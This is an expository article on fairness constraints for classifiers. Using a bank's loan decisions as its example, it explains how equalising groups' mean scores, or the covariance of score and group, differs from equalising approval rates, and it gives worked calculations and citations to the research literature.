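# Fairness constraints on classifier scores and on decisions: what is lost by equalising mean scores

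## Scores, thresholds and fairness in decisions

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that sorts new cases into classes. When it determines which people get something, such as a loan, a job interview or a university place, it can favour one group over another. Research on fair classification looks for ways to train accurate classifiers that avoid this. The task is complicated by the fact that most classifiers first produce a number, which is then converted into a yes or no.

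For decades, lenders have used statistical systems in deciding on loan applications. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe how such a system predicts the risk that an applicant will default, using inputs such as credit history, income and the amount requested. The prediction informs both the approval and the interest rate. Suppose that a bank only approves or refuses, and that its model gives higher numbers to applicants who are more likely to repay. This number is the applicant's score. The bank chooses a threshold and approves everyone whose score is above it. The yes or no is the hard decision. It discards much of the information in the score, since an applicant just below the threshold gets the same refusal as one far below it.

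Scores come on two scales. A margin score can be any real number and has its threshold at 0. In a linear model it is a weighted sum of the applicant's features plus a constant, the intercept:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Applicants with $f(x)=0$ lie on the decision boundary, and everyone else's score is proportional to their signed distance from it. A probability score lies between 0 and 1 and usually has its threshold at 0.5. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, gives both kinds of score. Its margin score is the log-odds of repayment, which $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ converts to a probability. Margin scores of 2, 0 and −1 become probabilities of 0.88, 0.5 and 0.27.

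Converting margins to probabilities keeps the applicants in the same order, so if the threshold is converted too, the hard decisions are identical on either scale. The conversion does not preserve averages, however. The mean of margins 2 and −1 is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62, but the mean of the two probabilities is 0.57. Fixing the margin threshold at 0 loses no generality, because a bank that wants to be stricter can lower the intercept, which has the same effect as raising the threshold.

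### Two fairness rules and their gaps

Suppose the applicants belong to two groups, A and B, and write $s$ for an applicant's group. Write $y=1$ for an applicant who would in fact repay. Demographic parity is the requirement that both groups receive approvals at the same rate:

$$P[f(x)>0 \mid s=A] = P[f(x)>0 \mid s=B]$$

Equal opportunity is the same requirement, applied only to the people who would repay:

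$$P[f(x)>0 \mid y=1, s=A] = P[f(x)>0 \mid y=1, s=B]$$

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, use the examples of a college and a bank to distinguish demographic parity from equal opportunity. A college might want a student body that is diverse in gender or race, which demographic parity expresses. With a bank, they say, it is normal for a group that repays less often to receive fewer loans, but anyone likely to repay should have the chance of a loan whatever their group, which is equal opportunity. Equal opportunity requires more data than demographic parity because it depends on the true labels, and a bank normally observes repayment only among the people it lent to.

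Real classifiers seldom meet either rule exactly, so it helps to have a number for how far off they are. The decision gap is the difference between the two sides of the equation. For demographic parity:

$$\mathrm{DDP}(f) = P[f(x)>0 \mid s=A] - P[f(x)>0 \mid s=B]$$

For equal opportunity:

$$\mathrm{DEO}(f) = P[f(x)>0 \mid y=1, s=A] - P[f(x)>0 \mid y=1, s=B]$$

The abbreviations stand for difference of demographic parity and difference of equality of opportunity. The classifier favours group A when the value is positive and group B when it is negative.

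A bank can satisfy equal opportunity without satisfying demographic parity. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. In both groups, the bank approves 90% of the future repayers and 20% of the future defaulters. Group A then gets 72 + 4 = 76 approvals and group B gets 45 + 10 = 55. The equal opportunity gap is zero, but the demographic parity gap is 21 percentage points.

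This bank also meets equalised odds, which is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires the groups to have equal approval rates among defaulters as well as repayers. del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, show that the conflict is unavoidable under this rule. The gap in approval rates between the groups equals the difference in their repayment rates times the difference between the approval rates of repayers and defaulters, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The gap is zero only if the groups repay equally often or the bank's decisions are unrelated to repayment.

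Equal opportunity alone is less restrictive, because it does not constrain the approval rate for defaulters. The bank could raise group B's approvals to 76 and still approve 90% of repayers, but it would have to approve 31 of group B's 50 future defaulters instead of 10.

### Why the rules look at decisions

Both rules apply to the decision, and the decision is what affects applicants. Someone who narrowly misses the threshold is refused a loan, just like someone who misses it by a lot. Regulators have also tended to count decisions. The best-known American measure is the four-fifths rule in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on employee selection. It compares selection rates, the shares of each group's applicants that an employer hires or promotes. Under the text in force (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the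 highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They may still find adverse impact above that line if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger difference based on small numbers.

The four-fifths rule uses the ratio of selection rates, whereas the decision gap is the difference between them. This matters when few people succeed. Selection rates of 76% and 55% fail the test, with a ratio of 0.72, but rates of 10% and 7% also fail, although they differ by only 3 points. Demographic parity is the limiting case in which the ratio is 1. Del Barrio and colleagues trace the idea to a Californian employment commission's use of the four-fifths rule in 1971.

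The rule's future is doubtful. It is part of disparate-impact law, under which an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that falls more heavily on one group, even without intent to discriminate. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give such claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional, but noted that they were still in effect. The commission plans to rescind them. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) projects final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, but there was no news of a final rescission by early December. The liability itself is in the statute, and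 private plaintiffs and state agencies can still rely on it.

The four-fifths rule covers employment, so it never applied to the bank's loans. US credit regulations had their own "effects test", which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed from 21 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains.

### The gap moves in jumps

A bank does not know the probabilities in the formulas above. It has a list of past applicants and has to estimate them by counting. The indicator function does the counting: $\mathbb{1}[f(x)>0]$ equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so its average over a group is the group's approval rate. With $n_A$ applicants in group A and $n_B$ in group B, the empirical decision gap for demographic parity is

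$$\widehat{\mathrm{DDP}}(f) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i:\,s_i=A}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)>0] \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i:\,s_i=B}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)>0]$$

For equal opportunity the sums and the counts take in only the applicants with $y_i=1$. (Lohaus and colleagues print $1/n$, with $n$ the size of the whole sample, in front of both sums. Their own definition of the gap calls for the group sizes.)

An example with ten applicants shows how this quantity behaves. The margin scores are 2.0, 1.2, 0.5, −0.3 and −1.1 in group A, and 0.9, 0.2, −0.4, −0.8 and −1.5 in group B. The bank approves three of the five people in A and two of the five in B, a gap of 0.2 in approval rates. It then becomes more lenient by raising the intercept, which adds the same constant to all ten scores.

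| Constant added to every score | Approved in A | Approved in B | Decision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| 1.1 to 1.5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.2 |
| above 1.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

As the intercept increases within a row, all the scores rise, but no applicant crosses the threshold, so the gap stays the same. At the edge of a row, one applicant crosses and the gap jumps by a fifth. Changing the weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$ has the same effect, because the decision boundary can tilt without changing any decision until it passes an applicant.

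This makes the decision gap hard to reduce in training. The usual algorithms use gradient descent, which computes how fast the objective changes as each parameter moves and then takes a small step in the direction that improves it. The gap's rate of change is zero inside every row of the table and undefined at the edges, so adding the gap to the objective as a penalty doesn't indicate which way to move the parameters, however unfair the current model is. More data does not fix this. With 50,000 applicants in each group, the gap changes in jumps of only 1/50,000 and its graph looks like a smooth curve, but the slope is still zero at almost every point.

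The second difficulty, which Lohaus and colleagues put first, is that the set of allowed settings can have holes in it, which makes it non-convex. If the bank accepts any gap up to 0.1, for example, it can add 1.0 or 1.6 to the scores, but not 1.3. An algorithm that searches such a set can get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but much worse than the best one. The bank could try every value of a single parameter, as in the table, but it could not do this with a few hundred weights.

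The last row of the table shows that the gap is informative only alongside a measure of accuracy. A bank that approves everyone or refuses everyone has no gap. Fair training therefore always aims to keep both the prediction error and the gap small.

Hard classifiers are not differentiable, so *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) trains a model with probability scores instead. The model draws each decision at random, so an applicant with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of approval, and the expected approval rate changes smoothly with the model's parameters. The bank in the example, however, approves everyone with a score of 0.7 and refuses everyone with a score of 0.4.

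### Two meanings of "relaxed"

Papers on fair classification often speak of relaxed fairness, and the word covers two quite different things.

Sometimes it means a tolerance. Exact demographic parity may be too much to ask in practice, so the developer chooses a small number $\tau$ and accepts any classifier with

$$|\mathrm{DDP}(f)| \le \tau$$

At $\tau = 0.05$ the bank may approve 60% of one group and 55% of the other. The constraint still limits the decision gap, which an auditor can check by counting approvals. It also still contains the indicator functions, so training is as hard as before.

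At other times it means a substitution. The developer replaces the indicator function with some function $g$ of the score that an optimiser can handle, a surrogate, and constrains the difference between the groups' averages of that:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i:\,s_i=A} g(f(x_i)) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i:\,s_i=B} g(f(x_i))\right| \le \tau$$

This does make training easier, depending on the choice of $g$, but $\tau$ no longer limits the gap in approval rates. If $g$ returns a margin score, then $\tau = 0.05$ means five hundredths of a unit of score, and the formula gives no way to convert that into percentage points of approvals. Lohaus and colleagues' main criticism of the methods they examine is that there is typically no guarantee linking the substitute to the true gap. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge a milder problem with their own approach, in which statistics computed on probability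 scores only approximately verify a rule designed for yes-or-no decisions.

The two relaxations usually appear together, with the substitute on the left of the inequality and the tolerance on the right. This adds to the confusion, because the notation is often the same as for a tolerance on the true gap. A developer can report that a model meets its fairness constraint to within 0.01 even if nobody has counted how many people in each group were approved.

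The dispute over mean scores is about substituting each group's average score for its approval rate. The simplest surrogate, $g(f) = f$, does this by dropping the threshold and keeping the score.

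## How a constraint on mean scores is built and why training stays convex

Substituting the score for the indicator in the empirical decision gap gives

$$G(f) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i:\,s_i=A} f(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i:\,s_i=B} f(x_i)$$

This is the mean-score gap, group A's average score minus group B's. The mean-score constraint is the requirement that $|G(f)| \le \tau$ in training.

The ten applicants in the table above have average scores of 0.46 in group A and −0.32 in group B, so $G = 0.78$. If a change in the weights raises one group B applicant's score by 0.1, $G$ falls by 0.02, even if that applicant stays far below the threshold. $G$ therefore gives an optimiser a direction in which to move the weights. Changing the intercept, however, shifts both averages equally, so $G$ stays at 0.78 in every row of the table, while the decision gap varies between 0 and 0.4.

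### The covariance version

*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019; preliminary versions 2017) derives the same quantity from statistical independence. Demographic parity means that the decision is independent of group membership, so the two have zero covariance. Because the decision is hard to optimise, the paper instead uses the covariance between group membership and the signed distance to the decision boundary (the score), which it describes as a "tractable proxy" for several definitions of fairness. However, decisions can be independent of group membership while scores covary with it, and scores with zero covariance can still produce unequal approval rates.

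A short calculation shows that this covariance is the mean-score gap in another unit. Let $s_i$ be 1 for applicants in group A and 0 for those in group B, and let $n = n_A + n_B$. The average of $s$ is then $n_A/n$, and the empirical covariance with the margin score is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i - \frac{n_A}{n}\right) f(x_i)$$

The bracket equals $n_B/n$ for everyone in A and $-n_A/n$ for everyone in B. Write $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_B$ for the average scores. Group A's terms add up to $n_A n_B \bar f_A/n$ and group B's to $-n_A n_B \bar f_B/n$, so

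$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,f) = \frac{n_A n_B}{n^2}\left(\bar f_A - \bar f_B\right) = \frac{n_A n_B}{n^2}\,G(f)$$

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) states this as a theorem. For the ten applicants the factor is 0.25 and the covariance is 0.195.

Because of this factor, a developer who uses the same covariance limit on every dataset allows the largest gap in mean scores where the minority is the smallest share of applicants. The factor is 0.25 when the groups are equally large and 0.09 when one of them makes up a tenth of the applicants, so a covariance limit of 0.01 allows a gap of 0.04 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. If the smaller group is 1% of the applicants, the same limit allows a gap of about 1, which on the log-odds scale is the distance between a 50% and a 73% chance of repayment.

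### The version for equal opportunity

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, start from equal opportunity. In the bank's terms, they take each group's average loss among the applicants who would repay and require the two averages to be nearly equal. If the loss is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, this is equal opportunity with a tolerance. They then replace that loss, in the constraint only, with the linear loss $(1 - y f(x))/2$, where $y$ is 1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters. Among repayers this is just $(1 - f(x))/2$, so equal average losses mean equal average scores:

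$$\frac{1}{n_A^+}\sum_{\substack{i:\,s_i=A\\ y_i=1}} f(x_i) \;=\; \frac{1}{n_B^+}\sum_{\substack{i:\,s_i=B\\ y_i=1}} f(x_i)$$

Here $n_A^+$ and $n_B^+$ count the repayers in each group. The labels alone determine who counts as a repayer, so the two sums run over the same people however the weights change, and the constraint is as easy to handle as the one for demographic parity. (Zafar and colleagues also limit differences in error rates, but some of their constraints for this are convex-concave, a harder form.)

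Lohaus and colleagues rewrite Donini and colleagues' constraint for demographic parity and find that it differs from the covariance constraint only by a constant factor. Everything said about $G$ below therefore applies to both constraints.

### What the constraint does to a linear model

Write a linear model's score as $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w \cdot x$ stands for the weighted sum of the features. The average score in group A is then the score of the group's average applicant, $w \cdot \bar x_A + b$, where $\bar x_A$ lists the group's mean income, mean debt and so on. Subtracting the same expression for group B removes $b$ and leaves

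$$G(f) = w \cdot u, \qquad u = \bar x_A - \bar x_B$$

The constraint $|G(f)| \le \tau$ is thus a pair of linear inequalities in the weights, $w \cdot u \le \tau$ and $-w \cdot u \le \tau$. The bank computes $u$ once, before training, and adds only these two inequalities to the problem, however many past applicants it has. The exact constraint, by contrast, contains an indicator for every applicant.

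Suppose the bank uses two features, income and savings, in units that put group A's means at (1, 2) and group B's at (0, 1). The difference in means is then $u = (1, 1)$, and the constraint is $|w_1 + w_2| \le \tau$. At zero tolerance it becomes $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so the weight vector must be orthogonal to the line joining the two groups' means. The remaining scores all have the form $w_1(x_1 - x_2) + b$, and the mean of $x_1 - x_2$ is −1 in both groups.

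This is a severe restriction. If higher income and higher savings both go with repayment, an unconstrained model would normally give both features positive weights. But if the constrained model gives income a positive weight, it has to give savings an equally large negative weight, so of two applicants with equal incomes, the one with more savings gets the lower score. With 50 features the constraint is much less severe, since it removes one dimension out of 50, but it can still reverse the sign of a weight.

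Donini and colleagues turn the zero-tolerance constraint into a preprocessing step. They solve $w \cdot u = 0$ for the weight $w_k$ of the feature on which the groups' means differ most and substitute the result into the model. Feature $k$ drops out, and every other feature becomes

$$\tilde x_j = x_j - \frac{u_j}{u_k}\,x_k$$

(Their final formula has the ratio upside down, but their solution for $w_k$ leads to the one above.) Each new feature has the same mean in both groups, so any linear model that uses only these features meets the constraint. In the example, the bank would be left with $x_2 - x_1$. With this step, Donini and colleagues use the standard algorithm to train a fair version of the Lasso, a method for fitting linear models with few nonzero weights. The result can differ a little from the solution of the constrained problem, because a penalty on large weights would no longer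 include $w_k$.

The bank needs to know applicants' groups to compute $u$, but not to score the applicants. Using group membership in the decision can itself be unlawful, known in American law as disparate treatment, so Zafar and colleagues compute the score from the non-sensitive features alone. If the bank did include group membership as a feature, the constraint would restrict very little, because the weight on membership could cancel any gap the other features produced. This amounts to giving each group its own intercept.

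### What convexity buys

A bank that trains by logistic regression with the constraint solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \beta\,\|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad -\tau \le w \cdot u \le \tau$$

The first term is the usual loss, which is large when a repayer has a low score or a defaulter has a high one. The second penalises large weights. Both are convex functions of the parameters. The allowed weights form a strip between two parallel planes. This strip is convex because every weighted average of two weight vectors in it also lies in it. The strip always contains $w = 0$, so the problem always has a solution.

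Every local minimum of such a problem is a global one. With $\beta > 0$ the best weights are also unique, so two teams using the same data and settings should get the same model, even with different software. If that model approves the groups at very different rates, the constraint is the cause, because the optimiser cannot have stopped at a poor local solution. The bank can use standard solvers for logistic regression with linear constraints. Donini and colleagues note that standard solvers for support vector machines, another family of linear classifiers, can also easily include the extra condition.

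Convexity also gives a price for the constraint. For each tolerance there is a penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ such that the constrained solution also minimises the training objective plus $\lambda\,|w \cdot u|$, with no constraint at all. This $\lambda$, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, is the rate at which the best achievable objective improves as the tolerance grows. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the unconstrained weights in the two-feature example are (0.6, 0.2) and that the objective is half the squared distance from them:

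| Tolerance τ | Best weights | Multiplier λ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 or more | (0.6, 0.2) | 0 | 0 |

At a tolerance of 0.2, allowing another 0.01 of mean-score gap lowers the objective by about 0.003, which is $\lambda$ times 0.01. Because $\lambda$ is measured per unit of mean score, the bank can't use it to work out how much the objective would rise if approval rates were made one percentage point more equal. In a non-convex problem, there may also be tolerances whose best solution no penalty weight reproduces.

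### Kernels and more than two groups

The argument needs the score to be linear in the parameters that training adjusts. It does not need the score to be linear in the applicant's features. Kernel methods take advantage of this. A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures how similar two applicants are, and the model scores a new applicant by similarity to those in the training data:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\, k(x_j, x) + b$$

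The decision boundary can now curve, but the mean-score gap is still a weighted sum of the parameters, $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. Here $v_j$ is training applicant $j$'s average similarity to group A minus their average similarity to group B. Donini and colleagues derive this form for equal opportunity, and Olfat and Aswani derive it for demographic parity in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017).

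More groups mean more linear inequalities. The lecture notes *In-Process Interventions* (Bellamkonda and Prodduturi, 2025) restrict Zafar and colleagues' method to a binary attribute, but Zafar and colleagues say it extends to attributes with several categories and to several attributes at once. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives a general form, in which a matrix $A$ holds the coefficients of the fairness conditions and the constraint limits the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $A^\top w$. With zero tolerance, the constraint becomes $A^\top w = 0$.

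Each added group can remove another dimension from the set of allowed weights. If a third group in the two-feature example has its means at (0, 0), the weights must satisfy both $w_1 + w_2 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0$. The only solution is $w = (0, 0)$, which gives every applicant the same score. Real models have more features, but the number of equations grows quickly when attributes are combined. Equalising mean scores across four ethnic groups and, separately, across two genders requires four equations, while equalising them across all eight combinations requires seven.

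### Where convexity ends

Even in logistic regression, the constraint is no longer convex if we average probability scores instead of margin scores. Suppose there is one feature and no intercept, the two members of group A have feature values 3 and −1, and everyone in group B has 0.5. With margin scores, the mean-score gap is $0.5w$, which is linear in $w$. With probability scores, the gap is 0 at $w = 0$, about 0.035 at $w = 0.5$ and 0 again near $w = 0.92$. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows weights of 0 and 0.92 but not 0.5, so the set of allowed weights has a hole, like the one the exact constraint produced.

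Convexity is also lost if the developer takes "signed distance" literally. The geometric distance from the boundary is $f(x)/\|w\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector, so a limit on the mean difference in distances is $|w \cdot u| \le \tau\|w\|$. With $u = (1, 1)$ and $\tau = 1$, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy this limit, but their average (0.5, 0.5) does not. Bellamkonda and Prodduturi use the score $w \cdot x$ as the distance, which restores convexity but makes the effect of the tolerance depend on the scale of the weights. Halving all the weights and the intercept halves $G$ without changing any decision. The two constraints are equivalent when the tolerance is zero.

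In a neural network, the score passes through several layers of weights, so neither the loss nor the mean-score gap is convex in those weights. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, point out that methods that depend on convexity do not carry over to such models, which more and more applications use. A developer who trains a whole network can still penalise the mean-score gap, but convexity is no longer a reason to prefer that gap to a closer approximation of the threshold. If the developer instead freezes a trained network and fits only a new final layer, as is common, the score is linear in the trainable weights and everything above applies again.

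### How hard the exact constraint is

Olfat and Aswani tried to constrain decisions directly. They gave each applicant a 0-or-1 variable tied to the sign of the score, which makes training a mixed-integer program. Two leading solvers, Gurobi and Mosek, were prohibitively slow except on very small datasets. Their constraint was stricter than ordinary demographic parity because it required similar approval rates at several thresholds at once.

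A theoretical result suggests that no algorithm will be fast on every dataset. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) study equalised odds. Their benchmark is the lowest hinge loss, the convex loss of support vector machines, among linear predictors whose decisions satisfy equalised odds exactly. They ask for a predictor whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of that benchmark and whose approval rates differ between groups by at most $\alpha$, both among repayers and among defaulters. If $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both below 1/8, any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, even if it may return a non-linear or randomised predictor. The proof assumes that refuting random K-XOR, a problem about random logical formulas, is computationally hard.

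Their proof takes an arbitrary classification problem as the data for one group and adds a second group with only two kinds of member. They set the proportions in the second group so that a predictor can meet the fairness rule at low loss only by classifying the first group accurately. A fast method for fair training would then also solve classification problems that researchers believe are intractable. Minimising the hinge loss of a linear model is convex without the fairness rule, so the difficulty comes from the constraint on decisions. The theorem covers equalised odds on worst-case data, and a bank's records may be far easier to train on than the constructed examples.

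Woodworth and colleagues respond with a substitute of their own, which they call equalised correlations. It requires

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,s)\,\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(f,y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,s)$$

For a linear model this is again one linear equation in the weights. If both groups repay at the same rate, $\mathrm{Cov}(y,s)$ is zero and the condition reduces to zero covariance between score and group, which is the mean-score constraint at zero tolerance. If the repayment rates differ, the condition lets scores differ between groups to the extent that the scores track repayment.

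### A derivation from bounds on the indicator

Olfat and Aswani also derive the mean-score constraint from the decision gap by means of inequalities, which might seem to supply the missing guarantee. Suppose all margin scores lie between $-M$ and $M$. Then

$$\mathbb{1}[f(x)>0] \le 1 + \frac{f(x)}{M} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\mathbb{1}[f(x)>0] \le -\frac{f(x)}{M}$$

Both are easy to check for positive and negative scores separately. Averaging the first over group A and the second over group B, and adding the results, gives a bound on the decision gap:

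$$\widehat{\mathrm{DDP}}(f) \le 1 + \frac{G(f)}{M}$$

The decision gap is at most $\Delta$ whenever the right-hand side is at most $\Delta$, which means $G(f) \le M(\Delta - 1)$. Swapping the groups gives $-G(f) \le M(\Delta - 1)$. Together these form the constraint that Olfat and Aswani print, $|G(f)| \le d$ with $d = M(\Delta - 1)$.

This $d$ is negative for any $\Delta$ below 1. With $M = 10$ and a permitted decision gap of 5 percentage points, $d$ is −9.5. No classifier can meet a negative tolerance, because the absolute value of a mean-score gap is never below zero. The tolerance reaches zero only at $\Delta = 1$, where exactly equal mean scores guarantee that the approval rates differ by at most 100 percentage points, which is true of every classifier.

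Olfat and Aswani then absorb $M$ into $d$ and let the developer set $d$. With a positive $d$ the constraint is usable, but the inequalities no longer connect it to any $\Delta$ below 1. They note that it is equivalent to Zafar and colleagues' constraint. They call the constraint "fairly weak" and add a second one on the spread of the scores.

They call the derivation a convex relaxation, which is also misleading, because a relaxation in the usual sense keeps every solution that the original constraint allows. Applying the same two inequalities in the other direction does give a relaxation, since any classifier with a decision gap of at most $\Delta$ has $|G(f)| \le M(1 + \Delta)$. In the example, this limit is 10.5, and the largest possible mean-score gap is 20. The limit would exclude some extreme classifiers but is far too loose to make the bank's approvals equal.

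Khatti and colleagues say the linear surrogate has no guarantee because its range is unbounded. Their bound for other surrogates requires values between 0 and 1 that lie close to either end, and raw scores do not meet this requirement. A bank that wants approval rates within 5 points of each other therefore has to train at several values of $\tau$ and count the approvals each time.

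## Why equal mean scores can leave unequal decisions

Suppose the bank uses probability scores and approves everyone who scores above 0.5. Here are two cases with five applicants in each group:

| Case | Scores in A | Scores in B | Mean scores (A, B) | Approval rates (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 80%, 40% |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.41, 0.49 | 40%, 40% |

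In case 1 the mean scores are equal, so the model meets the mean-score constraint even at zero tolerance, but the bank approves twice as many people in group A as in group B. Four of A's applicants score slightly above the threshold, which is enough for a loan but adds little to the mean. Group B's two successful applicants score high enough to offset the low scores of the three who are refused.

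In case 2 the bank approves two people in each group, which satisfies demographic parity, but the mean scores differ by 0.08. A tolerance of 0.05 on that difference would rule this model out. Equal mean scores are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for equal decisions. This also happens with real data. In Lohaus and colleagues' tests on descriptions of celebrity photographs, the models with the most equal decisions had much larger mean-score gaps than the models trained to equalise mean scores.

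With more applicants, the decision gap can be almost total. Suppose 99 of 100 applicants in group A score 0.501 and the other scores 0.301, while all 100 in group B score 0.499. Both groups have a mean score of 0.499, but the bank approves 99% of group A and nobody in group B.

A true relaxation of demographic parity, such as a tolerance on the decision gap, would allow every model with equal approval rates. The mean-score constraint excludes the model in case 2 even though its approval rates are equal, so the constraint is only a proxy. Developers who use it control mean scores in the hope of equalising approval rates.

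This matters when the bank wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by making its decisions fair. The lowest loss under a true relaxation is never higher than the lowest loss under the exact rule, so the bank can use it as a lower bound on the loss under exact parity. The lowest loss under the mean-score constraint can be higher than the loss under exact parity, because the constraint may exclude a more accurate model with equal approval rates, or lower, because the constrained model's decisions may still be unequal.

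### The sum of the gaps at all thresholds

An applicant with a probability score of 0.6 would get a loan at every threshold from 0 up to 0.6 and at none from 0.6 to 1. The score is thus the share of possible thresholds at which the applicant would succeed:

$$f(x) = \int_0^1 \mathbb{1}[f(x)>t]\,dt$$

Averaging both sides over a group turns the indicator into an approval rate. Write $r_A(t)$ and $r_B(t)$ for the approval rates that the groups would have if the threshold were $t$, and $D(t) = r_A(t) - r_B(t)$ for the decision gap at that threshold. A group's mean score is its approval rate averaged over all thresholds, so the mean-score gap is

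$$G(f) = \int_0^1 D(t)\,dt$$

On a graph of $D(t)$, this is the area above the axis minus the area below it. A gap in group A's favour at one threshold can therefore cancel a gap in group B's favour at another. In case 1 it does so exactly:

| Threshold | Approved in A | Approved in B | Decision gap | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
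| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 80% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0% | 40% | −0.4 | −0.12 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to zero (0.04 + 0.08 − 0.12 = 0). Group B would do better at a threshold of 0.7, which offsets group A's advantage at 0.5 in the average. But the bank's threshold is 0.5, so nobody in group B benefits.

In case 2 the decision gap is zero for thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55. Lower thresholds favour group B and contribute −0.24 to the difference between the two mean scores. Higher thresholds favour group A and contribute 0.16, so the difference is −0.08.

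A single threshold has no width, so the gap at 0.5 alone contributes nothing to the integral. It counts only to the extent that similar gaps occur at nearby thresholds. In the example where one group gets 99 approvals and the other gets none, the gap of 99 percentage points extends only from 0.499 to 0.501. A gap of one percentage point in the other direction, from 0.301 to 0.499, cancels it, because 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.01 × 0.198.

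If group A's approval rate were at least as high as group B's at every threshold, equal means would imply equal rates at all of them. Gaps can therefore cancel out in the means only when each group has the higher rate at some thresholds, as happens when the scores have the same average but differ in spread. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, explain that matching means is not enough because the groups' scores often still differ in higher moments, such as the variance. For example, if margin scores are normally distributed with mean −1 in both groups, but with standard deviation 1 in group A and 2 in group B, the bank approves 16% of A and 31% of B.

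The identity also holds for margin scores, with thresholds running over the whole number line. The ten applicants used earlier have a mean-score gap of 0.78. Adding a constant $c$ to every score has the same effect on decisions as using a threshold of $-c$, so the table of intercepts for those applicants lists the gaps at all thresholds below 0. These gaps contribute 0.26 of the 0.78, and the gaps at thresholds above 0, which correspond to a stricter bank, contribute the other 0.52. The gap at the bank's actual threshold is 0.2, which can't be calculated from the mean-score gap alone.

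### Log-odds and probabilities

The gap between two groups' mean scores in a logistic regression can be measured in log-odds or in probabilities, and closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. If one group has log-odds of 4 and −2 and the other has 1 and 1, both groups average 1, but their mean probabilities are 0.55 and 0.73.

The group with the higher mean score can even have the lower approval rate. In case 1 the mean probabilities are equal, but the mean log-odds are −0.12 in group A and 0.08 in group B. Constraining the mean log-odds to be equal would push the model to raise group A's scores relative to group B's, although group A already has twice the approval rate.

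The integral explains the difference. Let $t$ be a threshold on the log-odds scale and let $g$ be any smooth increasing function that converts log-odds into another score. The gap between the groups' mean converted scores is

$$\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i:\,s_i=A} g(f(x_i)) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i:\,s_i=B} g(f(x_i)) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} D(t)\,g'(t)\,dt$$

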